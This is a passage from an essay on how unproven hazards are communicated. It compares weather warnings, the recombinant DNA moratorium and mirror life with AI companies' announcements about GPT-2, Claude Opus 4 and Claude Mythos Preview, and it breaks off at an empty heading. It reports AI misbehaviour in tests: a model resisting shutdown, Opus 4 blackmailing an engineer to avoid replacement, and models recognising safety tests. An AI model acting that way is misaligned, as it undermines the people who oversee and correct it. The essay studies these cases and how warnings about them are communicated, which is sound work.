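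Forecasters get conflicting advice about when to issue tornado warnings. Lim and colleagues say that a forecaster who is undecided about a warning should issue it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, US forecasters have raised their threshold for warnings, and so give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his work with Sutter suggests that forecasters could not reduce casualties just by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

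The studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect occurs in some settings but is much weaker than in the fable. People did not stop responding to warnings altogether in any of the studies, even where most warnings were false.

People can also tire of accurate warnings. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to see how people reacted to more than 3,000 alerts. At first they sought shelter quickly, and the study estimates that public responsiveness prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties. The response then faded, and the accuracy of the alerts could not explain the decline. It was weakest when people had lived under a state of emergency for a long time. People who hear about a new AI danger every week may lose interest for the same reason, even if every report is true.

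Faulty equipment may damage trust more than an honest forecast that turns out wrong. An emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would panic, but would wait to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". LeClerc cites research on car warning systems which found that drivers tolerate false alarms better when they can recognise the cause, which people cannot do when a siren sounds for no reason.

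### Swine flu in 1976

A false alarm can also do harm without affecting trust, because precautions can injure people. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, a US Army base, died of a strain of swine flu that scientists feared was similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed the virus had infected about 200 other soldiers. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn.

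The epidemic never came. In December the government stopped the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later research put the additional risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred cases in total.

In the cost-loss rule, these injuries count towards C, the cost of precautions. They would have happened even if nobody had lost trust in public health officials.

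The scientists still had reason to give the warning, because they had evidence that a new virus was spreading between people, and a repeat of 1918 would have killed far more people than the vaccine harmed. But the government could have made and stored the vaccine, then started injections only if cases appeared elsewhere. Waiting would have been risky, since flu can spread faster than a country can vaccinate, but it would have kept the warning separate from the decision to act on it. Someone who reports a hazard in an AI model can also separate the two by setting out the evidence first, then saying what further evidence would justify each precaution.

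### Numbers and vague words

Researchers may worry that admitting their doubts will lead people to dismiss what they say. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the figures was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could have been due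 to chance. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range (4.58) as with no mention of uncertainty (4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the verbal statement.

Van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments and found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while stating the uncertainty in words reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. A speaker therefore loses very little trust by saying "between 2% and 13%", and somewhat more by saying "we aren't sure".

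Part of this difference is reasonable. The range in the first experiment showed readers that the estimate was accurate to within about 5%, while the verbal statement left them to imagine a much larger error. But the third experiment gave a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a far wider range, from 17,000 to 215,000, and trust in the number again hardly changed. Trust fell by about half a point when the same text gave only the range, and by a similar amount when it gave the estimate as 116,000 plus or minus 99,000. A researcher with a very uncertain result should probably give a best guess and then both ends of the range.

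Putting "an estimated" in front of the figure did not reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice that it expressed any uncertainty.

The results held up fairly well outside the laboratory. In October 2019 the BBC News website showed visitors different versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw no range, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In a separate experiment on migration figures, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but both groups reacted to stated uncertainty in the same way.

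All of these figures described the present or the recent past, and most came from official statisticians. Much of what people want to know about AI concerns the future, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future. The road-salting results are more encouraging because they involved forecasts and the students did better when they saw the probability, although those probabilities came from a tested weather model.

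A warning about AI often contains both kinds of uncertainty. In the shutdown example, the model resisted in 6 of 100 runs, so the researcher can say that the true rate under the same conditions is probably between about 2% and 13%. An estimate of the chance that a future model will cause harm by resisting shutdown is a forecast. If the researcher gives both numbers in the same sentence, readers may wrongly trust the forecast as much as the test result.

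### Messages about AI

In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that headlines warning of an AI catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Critics often object that warnings about human extinction have this effect. In the experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of present harms or as beneficial, and then said how much various risks worried them. Whichever headlines they saw, they worried more about present problems than about catastrophe.

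*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what individuals felt shortly after reading. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing, or a foundation with one grant to give, may have to choose. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

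Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that campaigners may do better to talk about nearby harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health, because these concern people more. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in the story. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that move people, which are not always the ones that inform them best. Their advice is useful to a campaigner choosing among several real problems, but a researcher who has found signs that a model resists shutdown can't make that finding more persuasive by talking about unemployment. The researcher can instead describe the first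 practical consequence, such as an office that cannot stop a program from deleting its files.

A live event can change people's minds much more than a headline can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew more about the subject changed their views less.

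There was no comparison group, and the views people report just after a talk may fade within a week. Even so, a rise of 20 percentage points in one evening is a reason for speakers to be careful. The people most likely to change their minds were those least able to tell a strong argument from a weak one, so a talk that overstated the danger might have shifted their views just as much.

None of these three studies varied who gave the warning, so they can't show whether people would more readily believe the shutdown result from the company that built the model, an employee who had resigned over it or a university laboratory. An experimenter could test this by giving three groups the same transcript and numbers and changing only the name at the top. The experiment would ideally ask separately whether people believe the result and whether they think the speaker is honest, because a company that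 admits a fault in its own product might do well on one question and badly on the other.

### How far weather is a guide to AI

People can see within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but warnings about advanced AI may stay unresolved for years. The students with the road-salting program saw 60 outcomes in one sitting, and a resident of the Southeast hears two or three tornado warnings a year. But if a laboratory has given two serious warnings about its models and neither has been settled, people can't learn from experience how often it is wrong, so a cry-wolf effect like the one LeClerc measured has little chance to develop.

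Leaving a deadline out of a hazard warning may not protect a laboratory's credibility. Tornado warnings leave a public record, yet people still misjudged that record badly, and their errors depended partly on how much they trusted the forecaster. Without such a record, people will have to rely even more on what they already think of the speaker. A person who distrusts AI companies may count a warning as false simply because nothing has happened yet, while another regards the same warning as still open. A deadline would help by giving both people the same date on which to check, as in "We think there is a 10% chance that this will cause a serious accident by the end of 2028."

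An AI company can gain from its own warnings, so people have more reason to suspect it than to suspect a weather forecaster or a statistical office. Some people accused National Weather Service forecasters of lying, even though the agency does not profit from tornado warnings. The statistical offices that supplied most of the figures in the trust experiments also have much less to gain than an AI company. Some readers may think a company that gives a range is candid, while others may think it is evasive, and we can't tell from experiments with official figures which reaction would be more common.

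The evidence on explaining false alarms probably applies best to AI hazards, because it depends less on how frequent warnings are. If the three-month follow-up shows that ambiguous instructions caused the shutdown result, the company should say so as prominently as it announced the result, and explain what was wrong with the first test. Otherwise many people will never learn that the alarm was false, and others may first hear so from someone who thinks the company made it up.

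## The recombinant DNA moratorium and later warnings by biologists

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain genetic experiments, although they had no evidence that such experiments had hurt anyone. The harm they feared did not occur. Their warning is one of the best-documented cases of researchers publicising an unestablished hazard in their own work.

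### From one experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was developing a way to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. He planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught on the course, telephoned Berg to warn him that the bacteria might escape and colonise people.

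*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute that works on AI risk, records that Berg was annoyed at first. But he consulted colleagues, and most of them disliked the plan too. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) dates Berg's decision to stop to early 1972.

None of these people thought a disaster was likely. David Baltimore, who advised Berg against the experiment, recalled that they considered the probability small but could not argue that it was zero. Mertz said she didn't want to be responsible even if the chance was one in 10^30. She almost certainly didn't mean the figure literally, since at those odds the expected number of deaths would be close to zero even if an accident killed everyone on Earth. But nobody had a better estimate to use in a cost-loss calculation.

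Pollack later said that he was free to worry because he knew the techniques well and did not need them for his own career. He thought that if he had been using them, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

Another scientist, Andrew Lewis, showed restraint in private. He worked at a US government institute, and in 1972 he began to receive requests for samples of a hybrid he had made from SV40 and a human virus. Scientists normally share such material once they have published their results. According to Peterson, Lewis wanted to send the hybrid only to laboratories that understood the risks and had suitable ventilation and containment, and the institute's director agreed. Similarly, some AI companies now give a new model to a few vetted users first.

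The problem grew in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting, about a much easier way to make recombinant DNA. Berg later said it could have been a high-school experiment. The participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish the request in *Science* as well. The Academy turned to Berg, who brought together a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 to write a second public letter.

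### What the letter asked people to stop

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

1. Making new plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, if these might give a strain antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that such strains did not already have. This included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combinations already existed in nature.
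2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids, other viral DNA or anything else that copies itself.

Because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, Berg and colleagues asked scientists who wanted to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids to weigh their plans carefully, but did not ask them to stop.

The letter's signatories wrote that some of the new molecules "could prove biologically hazardous", but acknowledged that their concern came from "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They explained that *E. coli* exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease, so new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants. They also admitted that the deferral would postpone some worthwhile research and might end some of it.

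However, the signatories gave no probability of harm. Berg said much later that the committee had believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero. A reader in 1974 who saw "serious concern" could easily have assumed that the experts thought the danger was likely. A sentence saying what the committee believed would have corrected that impression, and might have spared the signatories some of the later criticism that they had been wrong.

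Berg and colleagues said the deferral should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To make this happen, they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They asked people not to do certain experiments, but they did not try to keep the methods secret, and their letter lists papers that describe them.

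### From the moratorium to the guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. On the last evening the lawyers explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. Berg recalled that several scientists "blanched", and that afterwards people felt they couldn't leave without recommending something.

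The conference voted to let most of the research resume under safety rules, and to keep a few especially dangerous experiments on hold. In the summer of 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Even so, a litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria, so some 10,000 might survive if someone poured it down a sink.

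### Whether it was a good decision

Grace asks separately whether the danger was real, whether the fear was reasonable and whether the response worked. Separating these questions helps avoid outcome bias, because their answers differ.

The danger the biologists feared was close to non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that someone could still create a dangerous organism by accident, but that this was very unlikely because the organism would also have to escape and survive in the wild.

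Scientists still disagree about whether the fear was reasonable. In September 1974 the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that bacteria probably exchange DNA with other organisms in nature all the time, and that laboratory hybrids with any advantage would already be widespread. He was largely right, but nobody had yet shown how common such exchanges were. Berg later accepted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risk, but said that caution had been sensible when they had no data. Grace tentatively agrees, partly because most of the relevant scientists at the time thought the concern worth acting on. Berg and his colleagues also began by asking scientists only to defer two types of experiment for a few months. Justifying that takes a much lower probability of harm than justifying a permanent ban.

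By all accounts everyone complied with the moratorium, although no one enforced it and many scientists disliked it. The main source for this is Berg, who had every reason to think well of his colleagues, but even bitter critics of the process do not seem to have accused anyone of cheating.

The delay was longer than the seven months between the letter and Asilomar. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the letter, recalled waiting about two years to do the experiments he wanted. David Hogness, another signatory, complained in 1977 that a costly bureaucracy would hold up benefits such as insulin made by bacteria. Human trials of that insulin began in 1980, and it is hard to say how much earlier they could have started.

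Some of the people who gave the warning were also reluctant to give another. An official at the US National Science Foundation reported that Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, said she would not touch another public policy issue for 100 years. After Asilomar, there was a risk that experienced people would not want to give the next warning, as well as the risk usually discussed, that lost credibility would lead listeners to stop paying attention.

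The most useful side effect of the guidelines was better laboratory safety. Many of the new researchers had trained as biochemists and were used to sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth and pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits, which also protected them from natural diseases.

Berg thought the moratorium had won the public's trust because the scientists who most wanted to do the research had themselves pointed out its dangers. Still, an activist group sued the NIH over the guidelines, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some research at Harvard and MIT for several months. But Congress passed no law on the research, and the scientists kept rules that they could relax quickly. Grace points out that whether this was good for everyone else depends on whether scientists or governments should regulate such work.

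It is much less clear that the precautions would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real. Church and his colleagues later tested some of the weakened bacteria and found that they could live on nutrients from burst cells of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in guts and sewers. Grace also gives the example of organisms that escape about once a month. Rules that halve the chance of an outbreak help a great deal if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by a month if it could destroy civilisation.

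### The dissenters and the people left out

Three prominent scientists, Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, are usually named as voting against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. Watson had turned firmly against regulation within months of signing the letter. Cohen, who had also signed it and had developed the new methods with Boyer, objected to letting the organisers write up a "consensus" after everyone had gone home. The vote of Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, is less certain because the history that Grace relies on has a question mark after his name.

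Cohen described the conference as something like a witch hunt, at which people with contrary views were afraid to speak, and Boyer called it a nightmare. One observer counted no more than five or six hands against any part of the statement, but if Cohen and Boyer were right, this is weak evidence of what the scientists believed. The organisers had originally planned not to hold a vote because they expected to lose. They may have misjudged the scientists' views, or people may have been unwilling to oppose senior colleagues in public. A secret ballot would have helped to show which was true.

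The other side complained too. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers refused to publish its view at length beside their own. Forty-eight biologists petitioned the NIH in 1975 because they thought a draft of the guidelines had weakened the safety standards.

Other critics thought the wrong people were making the decision. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, pointed out that most participants came from fields that would benefit from the research. Few worked in the health sciences, and no one represented environmental interests. Berg was struck by how often the participants acknowledged the risks of other scientists' experiments but not of their own.

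At the opening session Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the new techniques in weapons. The organisers felt they had no special expertise in ethics and no control over germ warfare. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the conference had succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. That is plausible, since a four-day meeting that tried to settle the ethics of human genetics would probably have settled nothing. But after the fall of the Soviet Union it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. The conference had set aside deliberate misuse, already a realistic danger, to concentrate on accidents that turned out to be very unlikely.

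AI companies that test for accidents and misuse could make a similar mistake if they choose which hazards to test for based on what their own staff know how to measure. The narrow agenda at Asilomar would have been easier to defend if the organisers had named another body to deal with weapons and set a date for it to report.

### Bird flu in 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. That December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the conclusions without the methods. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread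 more easily between mammals, but the pause lasted about a year.

The journals withheld the methods for only a few months. In March the board changed its advice after seeing revised papers, and by the end of June the journals had published both in full.

This pause came later in the research than the one in 1974. The flu researchers stopped when the new viruses already existed, whereas Berg had given up his experiment before doing it. The flu researchers could use the pause to explain their work and discuss safety rules, but the most urgent question was who should learn how to make the viruses. Baltimore told Grace that a meeting like Asilomar might suit such decisions, which he said journal editors were then making.

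### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a reversed shape. The viruses and microbes that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either.

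According to *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), an announcement from the genetics institute JCVI, several of the 38 researchers had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. That makes the warning more credible, because they were giving up their own goal. The group concluded that nobody should make such organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Whereas Berg and colleagues had asked for a delay until scientists knew more, the mirror-life researchers put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to proceed, which is how Sachs interprets the strong precautionary principle.

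The researchers published a 300-page technical report on how feasible and dangerous mirror bacteria would be, and their announcement does not mention withholding any findings. This openness carried some risk. Two of the researchers acknowledged in Think Global Health in 2025 that an extremist group might want to use mirror bacteria as a weapon. But the report gave an attacker little immediate help, because the technology was at least ten years away and the idea was already public. Scientists had been warning of it since 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

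The warning seems to have had a quick effect. By 2025 the two researchers knew of no one who still aimed to make mirror life in the long term, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against it. In July 2026 Ireland reported that no group was known to be working on it, although the EU, the US and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. In November 2026 *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, from the research organisation RAND, still put the technology ten to thirty years away.

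Agreeing on which related research should stop has proved harder. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good medicines because they last longer in the body. The UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, written for the United Nations, describes their risks as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. But some mirror molecules would help someone build a mirror cell. The most important missing part is a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, so a ban on making one would be a fairly narrow way to limit the research.

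Some people have also asked who is publicising the danger. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, says that public funders paid for early mirror-biology research, while much of the recent effort to publicise its danger has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. That is a good reason for people outside those networks to check the biology, though it doesn't make the biology wrong.

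Researchers can test parts of the argument behind the warning about mirror bacteria, for example by exposing immune cells to harmless mirror molecules. But they cannot find out for certain whether the warning is correct without making a mirror bacterium, and so creating the hazard.

### How far AI resembles genetics in 1974

In 2015, when Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety work, the largest difference was timing. The biologists dealt with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore recalled little discussion of dangers five or more years away. Most work on AI risk at the time concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. That difference has shrunk, because companies now find worrying behaviour in models they have already built. Grace also noted that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk, which is no longer true.

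The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that voluntary agreement was easier in the 1970s because the field was small. But Boyer's method used ingredients that anyone could buy, so thousands of people could have broken the moratorium without being noticed. Few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, so it may be easier to bring them all into an agreement and to notice if one of them breaks it.

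**Commercial stakes.** The organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), noted that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use. The moratorium therefore delayed scientists' careers but cost companies almost no revenue. Berg believed that Congress later lost interest in banning the research because of its commercial prospects, and he advised publicly funded scientists to reach an understanding with the public before companies have money at stake. Frontier AI researchers can no longer follow that advice, because companies already have money at stake.

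Companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily and, according to Berg, more strictly than most universities. He thought they feared that neighbours would picket or close down a laboratory that ignored the rules. People who live near an AI company's offices have no special reason to fear its models, so the company faces less pressure of this kind.

The NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the US and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke its guidelines. Frontier AI companies rely on customers and investors, who mostly want faster progress. A government would need a law, or some other power over the companies, to have as much influence as the NIH had. But researchers observed the moratorium before the NIH had any guidelines to enforce, so funding explains their later compliance with the guidelines better than it explains the moratorium.

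The 1974 letter defined the risky work narrowly enough that a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. Berg and colleagues kept that list short partly so that others would accept it. Risky AI work is harder to separate out, because the same training run can make a model better at finding software flaws, writing useful programs and evading its overseers. The 2023 open letter on AI, for example, asked for a pause on all systems more powerful than GPT-4. A company can still define a narrow pause for a particular hazard. In the shutdown example, it could refuse to let the model run unattended with permission to edit system scripts, while continuing to offer it for other tasks.

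The moratorium produced little new evidence about safety. The participants at Asilomar were mostly guessing about the risks, and Krimsky reports that the NIH's later risk experiments left some core questions unresolved. Most of the reassurance came from resuming research under containment and watching for harm. When none appeared, the rules were relaxed. The NIH has amended its guidelines nearly 30 times.

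An AI company that delays a release can do better, because it already has the model and can run thousands of tests on it during the delay. A pause on training more capable models puts researchers in a position closer to that of the biologists in 1974. They gain time to improve their tests and safeguards, but they cannot study a model that does not exist yet. If they then resume in stages, they will have to interpret good results more cautiously than the biologists did, because some AI models, unlike bacteria, can recognise a safety test.

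## How AI companies have announced dangers in their own models

Unlike the biologists of 1974, AI companies warn about products they hope to sell, often on the same day they advertise what those products can do. Five of their announcements between 2019 and 2026 had very different results, largely because outsiders could check and act on some of the dangers but not others.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

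On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would not release the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI knew that the model could produce plausible text but had no evidence that anyone would use such a model to deceive people on a large scale.

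OpenAI published a paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave some outside researchers access to the larger versions so they could study misuse and how to detect machine-written text.

OpenAI's announcement described the decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Few readers would have learned this from headlines such as the Guardian's "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, titled his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI had let some reporters try the model in advance but had not given most researchers access, so the people best able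 to judge the danger had to rely on press reports.

Withholding the full-size GPT-2 delayed the public release of such a model by about six months. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own full-size copy, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train.

When OpenAI released its full model that November, it also published *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last step in the release added little danger. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too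 low to rely on alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, it would flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. People would therefore have written 84% of the flagged articles.

The lack of evidence of misuse is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI had not yet released the full GPT-2 model and people had mostly had access to weaker versions. Misuse may also have been rare because the delay worked, or it may have been common but hidden. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its later models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them. The company had therefore identified a real kind of misuse, but GPT-2 was probably too weak for it to matter much.

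If we count the GPT-2 warning as a false alarm, it did little direct harm, because researchers waited nine months for a model with little commercial value. The damage to credibility may have been larger. People still bring up GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release, and forget that OpenAI expressed doubts from the beginning.

### Claude Opus 4 and a danger that Anthropic could not rule out

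Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards it had never used before. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It said that it had ruled out the danger for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and that the safeguards were precautionary and provisional.

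Some of the evidence came from a small trial, which Anthropic described in the model's system card. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic judged this close enough to its limit to justify the safeguards. It added filters that block certain requests about weapons, and it strengthened its defences against theft of the model. The company withheld the plans and many details of its tests, which could have helped an attacker.

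Government testers in the US and the UK examined Anthropic's model before its release, but the public heard about the possible danger and the safeguards on the day the model went on sale. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company was not claiming to know for sure that the model was risky. This message was more accurate than "our model can help people make weapons", but harder to turn into a headline.

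Many journalists were more interested in another result from the same system card. In a test set in a fictional company, Opus 4 learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained in the system card that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, but a short news report could easily omit that condition.

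A system card can be a good way to publish a warning, because it has room for numbers and test conditions and because the company issues one with every major model. If a company routinely reports bad results, rivals also have less reason to wonder why it is reporting one now. But by the time a card appears, the company has usually decided to release the model, so readers can criticise the decision but seldom influence it. Cards also run to a hundred pages or more, and the company chooses which results to put in the press statement.

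### A trial with 153 novices

Better evidence about the biological danger came nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five tasks related to producing a virus. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

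This counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent virologists. It also suggests that Anthropic's written test may have exaggerated the practical danger, because a novice can copy a good plan from a model and still contaminate the samples.

But the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Unlike the main result, the results for single tasks slightly favoured the people with AI. 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with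 a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

We can infer even less from the trial about later models. Novices may fail because a model gives poor advice, because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because their hands are unsteady. A more capable model could give better advice, and perhaps help novices judge it, by asking better questions or examining photographs of the experiment. Better written answers wouldn't directly fix unsteady hands. Since the trial doesn't show how much each problem contributed, we can't extrapolate from it to a model released a year later. Anthropic's policy also concerned people with basic technical training, who may benefit more than complete beginners.

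Anthropic's decision was reasonable even if Opus 4 posed no danger. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would halve the damage from a $100 billion attack. Under the cost-loss rule, the safeguards are worth having if the chance of such an attack is above 0.1%. The trial should lower most people's estimates of the danger, but it was far too small to show that the chance was below 0.1%.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws that others could fix

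In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious flaws in widely used software. One flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not offer the model to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

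According to Ding, Anthropic published summaries of the model's test scores but kept the details of unrepaired flaws for coordinated disclosure. For some of the flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the document, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed, unchanged, when Anthropic published the hash.

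Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in an interview with Core Memory, a technology podcast. He had a point, since Anthropic was telling potential customers that it had a uniquely powerful security tool, but he also ran Anthropic's main competitor. His suspicion resembles the charge of criti-hype, but a warning can be good advertising and still be true. Ding notes that shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. The expansion suggests that OpenAI also saw reasons to restrict such tools, though it doesn't show that Altman privately believed Anthropic, because the programme had existed since February.

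Outsiders could examine the flaws without settling the question of motive. Later in April, Mozilla reported that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model completed a long attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop it, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

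Sceptics could also point to a test by the security company AISLE, which gave small, freely available models some of the code that Anthropic had publicised. The models recognised many of the same flaws, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was smaller than the announcement implied. However, AISLE had shown them the relevant pieces of code, and finding those pieces among millions of lines is a large part of the work. If small models can do more of this work than people assumed, that would weaken Anthropic's claim to be exceptional but add to the reasons for repairing the software quickly.

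A count of 271 flaws doesn't measure how many an attacker could have used, or how many attacks the repairs prevented. Still, each repair made the software a little safer, however the model really ranked against its rivals, so the warning would have done some good even if it were exaggerated.

### The Hugging Face break-in

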